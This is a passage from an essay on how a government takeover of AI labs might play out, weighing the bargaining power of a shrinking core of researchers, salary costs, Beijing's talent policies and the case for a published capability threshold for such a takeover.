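How much those 20 people could demand depends on who could replace them. If any of the other 180 could do the remaining tenth of the work, the lab could fill a vacancy in a day. If the work needed judgment that only the 20 had, each would have about ten times as much bargaining power as before. jhallard accepts that the last 50 people at a lab might keep enormous power indefinitely, and says nobody inside the labs knows whether they will.

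Even then, the state might find it easier to pay a small group. Paying 50 people $20 million each would cost $1 billion a year, less than a fifth of the cost of paying 5,300 people $1 million each. But 50 people can agree on a plan more easily than 5,300, and a rival could hire the whole group. Those who objected to working for the state might refuse any salary.

According to an article in The Cairo Review, Beijing can put far more pressure on its labs than Washington can, but its policy documents emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes. This suggests that Beijing still thinks it needs willing researchers. The article also argues that a nationalized lab could fall behind if its best researchers left, even with privileged access to the state's computing power.

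Waiting would also leave the state with less control over the most capable models in the meantime, and a crisis might force it to act before research was automated. jhallard thinks political incentives push toward acting now, although disrupting American labs could shrink the American lead over China, which was about seven months in early 2026.

A published capability threshold for a takeover would partly answer this question in advance. If the threshold were low, the takeover would come while hundreds of employees could still do serious damage by leaving. The lab would probably depend on fewer people by the time it reached a higher threshold. Staff could make the same prediction, and if they expected to lose their bargaining power before the lab reached the threshold, they would do best to demand written protection for their unvested shares now, while a threat to resign would still be effective.
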